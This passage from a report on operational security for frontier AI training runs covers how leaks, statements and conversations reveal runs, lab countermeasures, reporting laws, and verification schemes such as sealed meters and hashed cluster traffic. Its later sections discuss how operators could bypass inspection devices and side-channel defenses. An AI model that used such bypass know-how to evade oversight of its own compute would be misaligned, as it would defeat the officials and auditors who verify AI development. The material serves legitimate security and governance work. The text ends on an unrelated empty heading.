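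Companies more often announce computing capacity. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centers, starting in Texas and New York, and open them during 2026, according to Built In's *Anthropic to Invest $50B in Building U.S. AI Data Centers* (2025). Rivals could learn from this where and roughly when Anthropic would have more capacity, but nothing about its next model.

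### Why labs talk

Labs have good reasons to give up some secrecy. Investors want evidence that expensive chips are in use, and Zuckerberg was speaking to them on a call. Customers are less likely to sign with a competitor if they expect a better model from the lab soon. Ambitious engineers want to work on the largest projects, so OpenAI offered applicants for one Stargate job the chance to build "the world's premier supercomputer," Data Center Dynamics reported.

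Governments also expect some openness. OpenAI made its May 2024 statement while announcing a new safety committee, probably to reassure regulators and the public. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

Companies also make public statements to raise their standing among rivals. Musk called the Memphis cluster the most powerful in the world, which might impress a recruit or discourage a competitor's investors. A company that benefits from such a claim may make it whether a run has started or the machines are still being connected, which lowers the claim's likelihood ratio. A listed company's statements to investors deserve somewhat more weight than an ordinary boast because shareholders can sue if the company misleads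 them.

### Accidents, code names and press leaks

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that the company's publishing software made files public unless users changed a setting. The files included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos.

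Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training Mythos, which it called its most powerful model yet and far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. It planned to offer the model first to a small group of customers because it was expensive to run and could help hackers. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on March 26. The company closed public access to the files, blamed "human error," and confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers.

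This draft revealed several items from the critical information list: the run's existence, its completion, some of its results and the release plan. The details Fortune published did not include the run's dates, site or size. Other files described a private retreat for European chief executives and mentioned an employee's parental leave. Such details could help someone trying to approach Anthropic's staff or customers.

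Anthropic did limit the release as planned. It still restricts access to Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

Days after the first exposure, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), the security researcher Roy Paz said the code contained further evidence of the new model, under the name Capybara, and inferred that Anthropic would probably offer a fast and a slow version. The code was independent evidence because the two exposures came from separate mistakes, but it added little on the model's existence, which Anthropic had already confirmed.

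Labs also deliberately show unreleased models to the public under code names. In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users noticed its quality and suspected that OpenAI had made it. Two models with similar names followed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, one of its researchers confirmed that GPT-4o had been one of those two models. In August 2025, Google tested an image model the same way under the name nano-banana.

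Testing a model publicly under a code name gives the lab opinions from people who don't know whose model they are judging. It also gives rivals perhaps a week or two of warning and a chance to try the model. The code name hides the lab's identity only weakly, because users can compare the model's style and mistakes with those of models they know.

Press leaks can come much earlier. Reuters reported Anthropic's interest in chips about four months before the company confirmed it, and The Information reported its talks with Samsung a month before. But readers rarely know who the source is or why that person is talking. An employee may be repeating a rumor, and a supplier may want to appear close to winning a contract. Labs can also punish people for disclosures. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October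 2026, though the researchers dispute its account.

### Conversations and conferences

An observer can also ask employees about a training run. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated obtaining algorithmic insights through people as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels, and considered it the most serious kind of threat. They were particularly concerned that employees might reveal something in casual conversation, at a social event or in a conference talk, because technical controls cannot prevent this.

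Elicitation is conversation designed to draw out information without the other person noticing. Suppose a stranger at a conference dinner tells a researcher that she must be glad her big run is nearly over, and she replies that it has another month to go. By correcting the mistake, she has told the stranger when the weights will be ready to steal.

AI researchers may be easier to get information from than people in more secretive professions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the field encourages open discussion, and that researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak in a conversation at a party.

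These ratings are judgments about what is possible and don't measure how often such attempts succeed. Difficulty varies widely within the category. An amateur can talk to people at a conference, but only a capable intelligence service can train an agent for years and then place them in a job at a lab. Former employees are a simpler source, and some don't realize that what they know is confidential. The experts also considered badly configured software a risk at every level. Anthropic's exposed files are an example, since anyone could search them.

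### Comparison with physical signs

Signs from people can appear at almost any time, while the timing of physical signs depends on when construction and computing take place. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Sign | When it usually appears | What it can pin down | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Months before the work | Type of hardware, region, field of research | Easy |
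| Published paper | Months or years after the research | Method | Hard, because others can test it |
| Public statement | Any time, often when money or staff are needed | Sometimes a date or number of chips | Easy to exaggerate |
| Exposed document | Unpredictable | A model's name, results and release plan | Possible, at some cost to reputation |
| Private conversation | Any time | A single fact, such as an end date | Easy, and the speaker may be mistaken |
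| Satellite image | During construction and at opening | Power, often within a factor of 1.4 | Hard for a large site |
| Fast power readings | During the run | Start and end dates | Hard to imitate, but smoothing can hide the rhythm |

Most errors in evidence from hiring, publications and public statements probably come from exaggeration, changed plans and careless interpretation rather than deliberate deception. A misleading job advertisement is much easier and cheaper to produce than a convincing imitation of a 500-megawatt data center, but it would waste recruiters' time and annoy the people the lab hopes to hire. A false statement about a run could also mislead investors.

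People can also explain things that instruments cannot measure, such as the purpose of a run or the reason it failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that interviews and whistleblower programs were likely to help inspectors check many kinds of claims, but that identifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to deceive them. Later experiments with power readings have been more encouraging, but the readings still cannot show what a model is for. Inspectors have an advantage over spies because they can question the same person twice and ask to see records.

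## Ways to limit the indicators, and what they cost

A lab that never advertised a job, published a paper, borrowed money or bought electricity would reveal very little, but it could not train a frontier model. Labs therefore have to decide which indicators are worth removing. They do this in the last two OPSEC steps, risk assessment and countermeasures.

### How doctrine weighs a countermeasure

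According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a countermeasure can keep an adversary from detecting an indicator, attack the adversary's means of collecting it, or lead the adversary to misinterpret it. An army can do all three, for example by moving supplies at night, jamming a radar or setting up an empty camp. A lab has fewer options. It can control what its staff do and publish, and obstruct collection on its property with shielded rooms and encrypted networks, but it can't lawfully break into a rival's computers. Misleading analysts also carries legal risks.

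In the risk assessment, planners first list possible countermeasures for each vulnerability. The commander and staff then estimate how much time, resources and personnel each one would take and how much it would interfere with other work. They compare this with the harm an adversary could do by exploiting the vulnerability. Under doctrine, a countermeasure is inappropriate if it would hurt the mission more than the adversary could. Leaving a vulnerability open is also a risk, so the commander has to approve that choice. In a lab, the equivalent would be whoever runs the training program.

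The 1991 doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggests asking what will happen if the organization adopts a measure, if it doesn't, and if the measure fails. The 2016 edition adds the question of what new indicators the measure could create.

### A worked example

The hypothetical observer from the earlier example starts with a 20 percent probability that a run has begun at a site, then sees three signs with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5. To remove a sign, the lab has to make it equally likely with and without a run, so that its ratio falls to 1. The lab could do this for the night shifts by having the cooling technicians work nights every month.

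| Sign removed | Posterior odds | Observer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Engineers' withdrawal from a conference | 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Newsletter report | 0.25 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 0.53 |
| Night shifts | 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Whether a reduction is worth its cost depends on what the observer will do. Suppose the observer is a rival that will try to recruit the site's technicians if the probability passes 50 percent, and that this would cost the lab $1 million. The lab must choose its measures before it knows which signs will appear. With these ratios, the probability passes 50 percent only if the observer sees both the night shifts and the newsletter report, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of runs. Permanent night shifts would prevent this, saving the lab an average of 0.3 × $1 million =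 $300,000 per run. The lab should pay for them if they cost less than that between one run and the next, and otherwise accept the risk.

Sending the two engineers to their conference would take only a few days of their time. But doing this alone would not help the lab, because the other two signs would still raise the observer's estimate to 60 percent. A lab that started with the easiest fix might stop there, believing it had solved the problem.

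If the newsletter got its story from a technician on the night shift, the two signs count as one, and permanent night shifts remove both. The observer's probability then falls from 0.53 to 0.27, so it helps to check whether several signs share a cause before addressing each one separately.

### Measures a lab can lawfully take

The costs in this table are judgments, and most would vary a great deal from lab to lab.

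| Measure | Critical information it protects | Main cost | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of job advertisements | Site, dates, type of hardware | Fewer suitable applicants | That the lab is hiring, and employees' own online profiles |
| Review of papers and talks | Method, results | Slower science, less appeal to researchers | Anything people can learn from the released model |
| One policy for executives' statements | Dates, scale, planned release | Less publicity | Whatever the law requires the company to disclose |
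| Announcing capacity but not its use | Purpose, start date, share of a site | A less exciting story for investors | The site and its size |
| Confidentiality terms with suppliers | Dates, share of a site | Higher prices, fewer bidders | Totals in suppliers' accounts |
| Compartmentalization | Method, intermediate results, dates | Slower research | Often, that the project exists |
| Release testing under neutral names | Planned release, results | Less useful feedback | The model's style and ability |
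| Shielding and distance | Method, private conversations | Construction, sometimes years of it | The building, its cooling and its power supply |
| Surveys by an outside team | Whatever the team manages to find | A few weeks of specialists' time | Signs that cost too much to remove |

### Advertisements, papers and executives

The least disruptive change is to remove dates and places that readers don't need. Job applicants need to know the skills, pay and region, but rarely the month a data hall will open. Removing the skills would hurt recruitment much more, since companies that compete for specialists tend to list more skills, even at the risk of informing rivals. The lab also has to read its contractors' advertisements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1991 about companies whose advertisements reveal that they have a contract on a classified system, and a cooling firm that advertises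 its work for a well-known AI company creates the same problem.

For papers and talks, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend security training at level 2 but formal review of publications and social media only at level 4, which is meant to stop leading state services. Review makes a lab less appealing to scientists who want credit for their work. A fixed delay for every paper on a subject, like the six months reported at Google DeepMind, avoids singling out the important ones. A short list of topics that staff may not discuss would also help.

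Executives are harder to control, and they often know the dates. It might work to have a policy that nobody comments on when or where the lab trains, even in months when it has nothing to hide. The lab would lose some publicity, such as the attention Elon Musk got by announcing that training had begun in Memphis.

A lab could keep most of the benefit of publicizing a data center by announcing its capacity without saying how it will be used. Anthropic's $50 billion data center announcement named two states and a year but no model. OpenAI announced that early training had begun at Abilene. It would have lost little by leaving that detail out, since investors could still see that the site was open, and outsiders would have found it harder to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

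### Suppliers and testers

A contract can bar a supplier from naming the lab, the site or a delivery date in its marketing, and can require it to share the schedule only with employees who need it. Some suppliers will want more money in return, because naming a well-known customer helps them win others. The contract's value may still appear in a publicly listed supplier's accounts. Nondisclosure agreements with local officials damage trust among residents who learn of the project late.

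People who test a model before release know that it exists and how good it is, and some of them can copy it. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe how the French lab Mistral shared a full model with a few companies, and how an employee at one of them leaked it in January 2024. The first LLaMA model leaked a week after Meta announced it. Labs could limit outsiders to sending a model questions, but Volkov and colleagues argue that safety auditors also need to examine its internal workings.

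Volkov and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure reading rooms, where they leave their phones at the door, or on locked-down laptops without ports for copying files. Either would make it much harder to take the weights, though an auditor could still remember a test score. The researchers leave open whether a reading room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten.

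Names and dates are easier to protect. A lab can give testers a meaningless label instead of the model's internal name and withhold the planned release date. It can also keep draft announcements off any publishing system that makes files public by default, which would have prevented the leak of Anthropic's Mythos draft.

### Compartmentalization in practice

Before the 1991 Gulf War, a small group in Riyadh planned the American air campaign in such secrecy that the group became known as the Black Hole. It grew to only about 30 people. Most of the surrounding air force headquarters learned the plan just hours before the attack, according to an official account reprinted by the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

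Compartmentalization means giving each person or supplier only the information their work requires. For example, a lab could tell the scheduling team the day a training run will start, the cooling contractor the week, and everyone else the quarter.

Compartmentalization is harder to apply to methods, because researchers improve methods by discussing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle for protecting insights, and illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how an efficient new training recipe depends on the data. At a lab with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At security level 2, the head of the other team sends her a summary instead, because she doesn't need the recipe.

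Each later level adds more steps. At level 3, each project has a code name, and software flags the summary as the first transfer between the two teams. At level 4, two people must approve it, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source of a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place, with two people present.

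The change at level 2 seems the best trade-off. A thief who takes over Dr. Chen's account no longer gets the recipe, and Dr. Chen loses only the time it takes to ask. The higher levels protect against spies and state hackers, but a question that once took a minute could take days.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes "information tenting," which limits employees' access to projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas.

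The system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. All three articles seem to draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another, and none measures the slowdown. The system also failed to hide the existence of Strawberry, which Reuters reported on in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1.

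In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is working out how labs could withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states, so this objection comes from someone who wants much stronger security. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about a similar tradeoff, whether the protection from strict measures was worth the burden. Those who wanted strict measures generally accepted that the burden was heavy, and those who stressed the burden didn't dispute the need for security.

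### Shielding and distance

Some physical protection is simple. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend blinds, privacy film or partitions to stop people outside from reading a screen or whiteboard. At level 4, they add soundproof rooms, noise generators and metal shielding that blocks radio signals.

*Security Architecture*, part of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, calls for dividing a site into red zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to that information. It also calls for radio shielding, power conditioning and controlled entrances.

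These measures mainly protect methods and conversations. A wide strip of land between the fence and the building also keeps antennas and microphones at a distance, but it doesn't hide the site from satellites. Companies that smooth their power draw to protect the grid also hide the rhythm of training, though the start and end of a large job may still be visible. A lab that mainly wants to hide its dates should therefore restrict who can read its power records before it pays for metal walls.

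### Asking outsiders to reconstruct a run

A lab can't easily judge what its own signs reveal to outsiders because its staff already know what they mean. The Purple Dragon teams dealt with this by following operations as an enemy would see them, and the US military still uses the method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for an internal assessment every year and, at least every three years, a survey by outside specialists who use the collection techniques of known adversaries.

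An inspection checks whether people follow the rules, while a survey may find that a rule itself is creating indicators. Under the 1991 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed no grades or punishments, and survey teams did not give their reports to the unit's superiors. People are more likely to show a team their actual habits if doing so can't get them into trouble.

A lab could give a few outside analysts a month, a modest budget and no inside access, and ask them to reconstruct its last training run from open sources. They would estimate when the run began and ended, where it took place and how many chips it used, and assign a probability to each answer before the lab revealed the correct ones. The lab could then identify which indicators led to the correct answers.

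The lab should also ask a second team to guess the same dates using only its past releases. If the first team does no better, the advertisements and permits probably reveal little about timing, and the lab does not need to limit them. One training run is too few to settle the question, but a lab that trains several models a year could repeat the exercise much more often than the military does. The lab would need to protect the finished report, because it would save a spy a month of work.

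Labs have said little in public about whether they run such surveys. A lab that doesn't run them learns mainly about leaks that reach the press, and may never find out that a rival has worked out the lab's schedule.

### When secrecy becomes a sign

Suppose the invented lab worries that its engineers' canceled conference talks will reveal a run, so it bans all outside talks when one is about to begin. The ban is in force in 90 percent of months when a run begins and 10 percent of other months, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. For an observer who notices it, the ban alone raises the odds of a run from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and so reveals as much as the three original signs did together.

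The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that putting camouflage on buildings that had none before can indicate preparations for military action. They also advise following normal leave policies for as long as possible before an operation. Ending a measure can reveal just as much. If the lab lifts its ban when the run finishes, the next conference talk reveals the end date.

A lab can keep its measures in place all year so that their timing doesn't reveal a run, but it then has to live with their drawbacks all year. It could review every talk indefinitely, but a permanent ban on talks would drive researchers away. A measure that a lab can't keep up permanently is often a poor choice for hiding the date of a run, even if it works well for a week.

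### Why false signals suit companies badly

Military doctrine distinguishes OPSEC, which withholds information, from deception, which misrepresents it. The armed forces may create false indicators to confuse foreign intelligence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not authorize OPSEC planners to run deceptions and leave them to specialists with separate authority.

A company has much less freedom. In the United States, the securities regulator's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not break the part of the rule on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A lab may therefore decline to say whether a run has started. A lab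 that announces a fake delay to mislead a rival may also mislead its shareholders, who read the same announcement.

False signals also conflict with safety reporting. Officials and outside auditors need to believe what a lab tells them about its models, and they would have good reason to doubt a lab that had planted false stories about its training. The lab's own staff might also believe the stories and hire people or order equipment for a project that doesn't exist.

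False information also has a narrower use inside a lab. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include canary traps, in which different people receive slightly different versions of a sensitive document. If one version leaks, the lab knows whose copy it was. This doesn't require a false public statement, but an altered training recipe could spoil an experiment if someone used it by mistake.

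### What frameworks ask for and what labs do

Most published frameworks concentrate on stopping theft. The SL5 Task Force (2026) published the first version of its standard in March and updated it in June. The task force wants labs to be able to reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, but none devoted to what a lab reveals in permits, advertisements or interviews.

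The work is still in the standards and prototype stage. According to a staff profile from the research training program MATS, the team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs and aims for secure ones by 2028. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, also proposes basic security measures for AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

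Much less is known about compliance. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from conversations with the companies that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2 of RAND's scale for protecting weights and moving toward level 3. A few might have begun some level 4 work, while others were much further behind. This personal estimate is now a year and a half old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who did not audit any lab, think many developers have probably already put the first two levels for insights in place. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defense contractors do.

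The top levels may not suit the industry as it is. For level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose limiting some insights to people with a government clearance or an equivalent check. Thiergart objects that US clearances take too long and that a very large share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Moving engineers to remote, guarded sites would also be extremely hard because, according to Thiergart, none of them want to move.

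### What a lab can realistically protect

A lab cannot hide a large site, but it can keep private which part of the site it uses for a run, unless a landlord or supplier reveals it.

Exact dates are the best candidates for protection, because they need to stay secret for only weeks or months. An observer may still be able to infer from chip deliveries which half of the year to watch, but a thief who wants newly finished weights needs a more precise date. The end date is probably harder to hide than the start, because testers, marketing staff and early customers become involved around that time.

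Intermediate results can also stay private until release if few people see them. News of a failed run is harder to contain, since the failure may leave dozens of people disappointed and some of them looking for new jobs. A lab can slow the spread of its methods, but should expect the simple and valuable ones to leak or for someone else to discover them. Even a few months' delay may be worth the effort if the method makes every later model cheaper to train.

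A lab could reword its advertisements, agree on a policy for executives and commission a first survey within weeks. Secure buildings and personnel checks take years, so a lab that might need them in 2028 has to start before it knows whether the threat will justify the expense.

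## Limiting what rivals see while informing the government

A contract can stop a cooling company from advertising the month a data hall opens. This hides the month from rivals, but also from any official who reads the advertisements. Any measure that hides information from rivals is compatible with oversight if the government receives that information another way.

If a lab hides a public signal from rivals and informs the government confidentially instead, its reports have to be about as quick and trustworthy as the signal they replace. Epoch AI can study a satellite image of a site without the owner's help, so the owner has little influence on the result. A lab has an interest in what its own report says, so a confidential report fully replaces the image only if someone can check it.

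### The test applied to each kind of sign

The last column describes the United States in December 2026.

| Indicators | What a lab might hide from rivals | Official channel that could replace it | State of that channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Which building, or what share of it, a run uses | Confidential register of large clusters and their users | No federal reporting duty since January 2025 |
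| Power | Fast meter readings, schedule for raising the load | Utility records, sealed meters | Utilities know the totals; sealed meters are still research |
| Orders | Customers' names, number of chips, delivery dates | Export records, unredacted contracts | Exists, but for export control and investor protection |
| Staff | Project names, who works on what | Protected reports by employees, interviews | Some safety staff have protection in California |
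| Statements | Start and end dates, results, planned release | Notice of a run, testing before release | Testing is voluntary; no general duty to give notice of a run |

Secrecy about orders does the least damage to oversight, because the SEC can ask to see the full text of a contract that is redacted for the public. Secrecy about a run's start date does the most. If a lab keeps the date from rivals, officials probably won't know it either, unless the lab volunteers it or an intelligence agency finds out.

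Even with a confidential channel, officials may remain uninformed. Regulators in Louisiana could read Meta's power contract, yet one of them voted on the power plants without knowing how much electricity the data center would use.

### What the law requires labs to report

The table compares the main legal duties and voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | When it applies | Who may see the report |
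|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Before or during training, above 10^25 operations | European Commission; the public sees a list of models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mostly after training, at release or after an incident | The public for release reports, state officials for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Mostly after training | The public for safety plans, state officials for incidents |
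| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | After training, up to a month before release | Federal agencies, some infrastructure operators |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not tied to any stage of training | Mainly each company's auditor and board |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm across the whole EU market. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. A lab that has reserved 100,000 H100s for a month knows before training starts that its model will pass the threshold. Even if the lab counted the two weeks from when the model passed it, about three days into training at 40 percent of peak speed, the notice would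 be due around day 17 of a 29-day run.

The notice must show that the model meets the condition, so it covers the compute but not the site or the start date. The Commission can also request technical documentation, which includes the compute, the training time and the energy used. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's published list of models reveals that a run took place but need not reveal its details.

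The Act exempts research and development before a company places a model on the market, yet a notice can be due before training ends. The exemption also makes it somewhat unclear whether the Act covers models that a lab only uses internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework. By default, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally every three months. Officials can receive these summaries before a model is released, but the summaries describe risks rather than schedules.

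All developers above the threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. This fits the compatibility test fairly well, because the company preserves the redacted information and the public knows that something is missing.

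New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was not yet in force in December 2026. As amended, it largely follows California's law. The main difference is a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The 10^26 threshold in both states already looks high. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, so SB 53 does not require release reports for them. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many of them.

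### What Washington learns, and when

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they had planned or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. Owners of clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports.

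That order would have filled the gap for sites and much of the gap for statements. Trump signed its replacement, which applies later in a model's life, on June 2, 2026. It lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

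PPC Land (2026) calls the logic of the new order "structurally identical" to that of the review Trump had abolished, because both let officials see powerful models before the public does. The timing is quite different, though. An agency that first sees a model a month before release sees it too late to inspect the training run.

The June order also encourages labs to give certain operators of critical infrastructure early access to models. This may help the operators prepare for what a model can do, but each operator then knows that a release is about a month away, so a lab would have to ask them to keep the date confidential.

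The rules for this vetting are confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the AI policy advocacy group ARI sent to Trump on September 9, urged the administration to publish them. Publication seems compatible with OPSEC, because rules about what a lab must submit, and by when, reveal nothing about any particular run. It would also let outsiders judge whether officials receive enough information.

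The White House Accord followed on September 29, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. Its four points concentrate on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The government announced no way to enforce them, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding."

The companies later agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish their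 work.

None of these five steps involves reporting to the government, so the Accord does not yet give officials the information they lose when a lab hides its activity. It could become useful if the auditors gain access to training records and officials can ask them to confirm specific facts. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, and his office is used to handling secrets.

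### Protected channels for energy and infrastructure data

The United States already has ways for companies to give officials sensitive information about infrastructure without making it public. One is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002. If a company volunteers information about the security of critical infrastructure and CISA accepts it into the program, the information is exempt from federal and state public records laws. Regulators can't use it against the company, and opponents in a civil lawsuit can't use it without the company's consent.

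The program covers only information that companies volunteer. If a law already requires a permit application or an emissions figure, the company can't make it secret by also sending it to CISA. This limit is sensible because residents need those documents, but the program therefore can't hide much of the paperwork a large site generates.

Energy regulators have a separate category, Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information, for engineering details that could help someone plan an attack on the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can withhold such details for up to five years at a time and share them with people who show a need and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A detailed diagram of a data center's substation might qualify, but the site's general location does not.

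The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this can include information a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A training schedule would probably meet that standard.

These channels could carry most of what officials would want to know about a site. A lab could, for example, tell the Energy Department how fast its load will rise, while the public permit states only the maximum load. But none of the officials who receive this information has a duty to ask about training. CISA wants to know whether a substation is vulnerable, and a utility regulator wants to know who will pay for it.

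### Meters that report only an answer

An official who receives a lab's report still needs a way to check it. A power meter could help if nothing smooths the load, but its full record would also show a rival when the run took place. A trusted meter would therefore analyze the readings inside a sealed case and report only a result, such as whether the pattern is consistent with what the lab declared.

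Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. For the first, they suggest having secured chips repeat part of the declared work. For the second, power sensors would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the work done at the site. The chips need the lab's code and data, but the inspectors see only the result.

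Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems for the sensors and for security features built into chips. They expect that operators could bypass both until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that a badly designed system could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

### Hashed records of a cluster's traffic

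A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to recover a large file. A lab can hand over a hash today and the data later, and the recipient can confirm that the lab has not changed the data since.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole data center. The proposed device would work in four steps.

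1. It sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world and intercepts everything that passes.
2. It removes variable details that could carry hidden messages, then calculates hashes of the traffic.
3. The inspector receives the hashes, and both sides record the time. The lab keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The lab sends it to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work could have produced it.

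The lab can watch the line that carries the hashes to the inspector and confirm that nothing else gets out. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. This is valuable between rival states, since each would suspect the other of tampering with a shared chip.

Cankaya and colleagues intend the device for clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and focus on traffic from models that serve customers. It aims to stop the results of secret computation from leaving the building unrecorded, but does not prevent the computation itself. Most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building, so inspectors might also need taps on the internal network, which the researchers leave to later work. The lab must store a great deal of data for as long as the agreement lasts.

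In April 2026 the device was still a specification. The researchers expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, far less than a data center. They did not design the facility that would check the data, and it is hard to repeat an AI model's work precisely enough to compare the results.

The design also depends on all traffic going through the device. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether an operator could bypass it. Its author expects that inspectors at a guarded site could make a bypass too risky, using equipment that costs less than 1 percent as much as the cluster. This estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the full set of defenses.

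The author reasons, in part, that inspectors can tolerate small leaks. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same leak could reveal a date in a fraction of a second, since a date fits in a few dozen bits. Defenses that are good enough to prevent the theft of weights may therefore be useless for keeping a schedule secret.

Inspectors would also open some of the hardware. If they check *n* devices at random and a fraction *p* of all devices have been altered, the survey gives the chance of finding at least one as:

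chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of the servers were altered, checking 60 would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. This assumes that inspectors never overlook an altered server, which is optimistic if a capable state altered the servers.

Labs could use hashes in a simpler way now. Before a run, a lab could write down the start date, site and planned compute, and give an auditor only the hash of that document. When the lab reveals the document after release, the auditor can confirm that it wasn't changed. The lab would have to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, a spy who obtained the hash could find the contents by hashing guesses until one matched. Pairing every date in a year with each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list gives about 36,000 combinations, which the spy could test in less than a second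 for each guess at the compute.

This proves only that the lab hasn't changed its account, which may still have been false. Officials also learn nothing from it until the lab reveals the document, so it can't replace advance notice to a government that may need to act during the run.

### The Medicare portal

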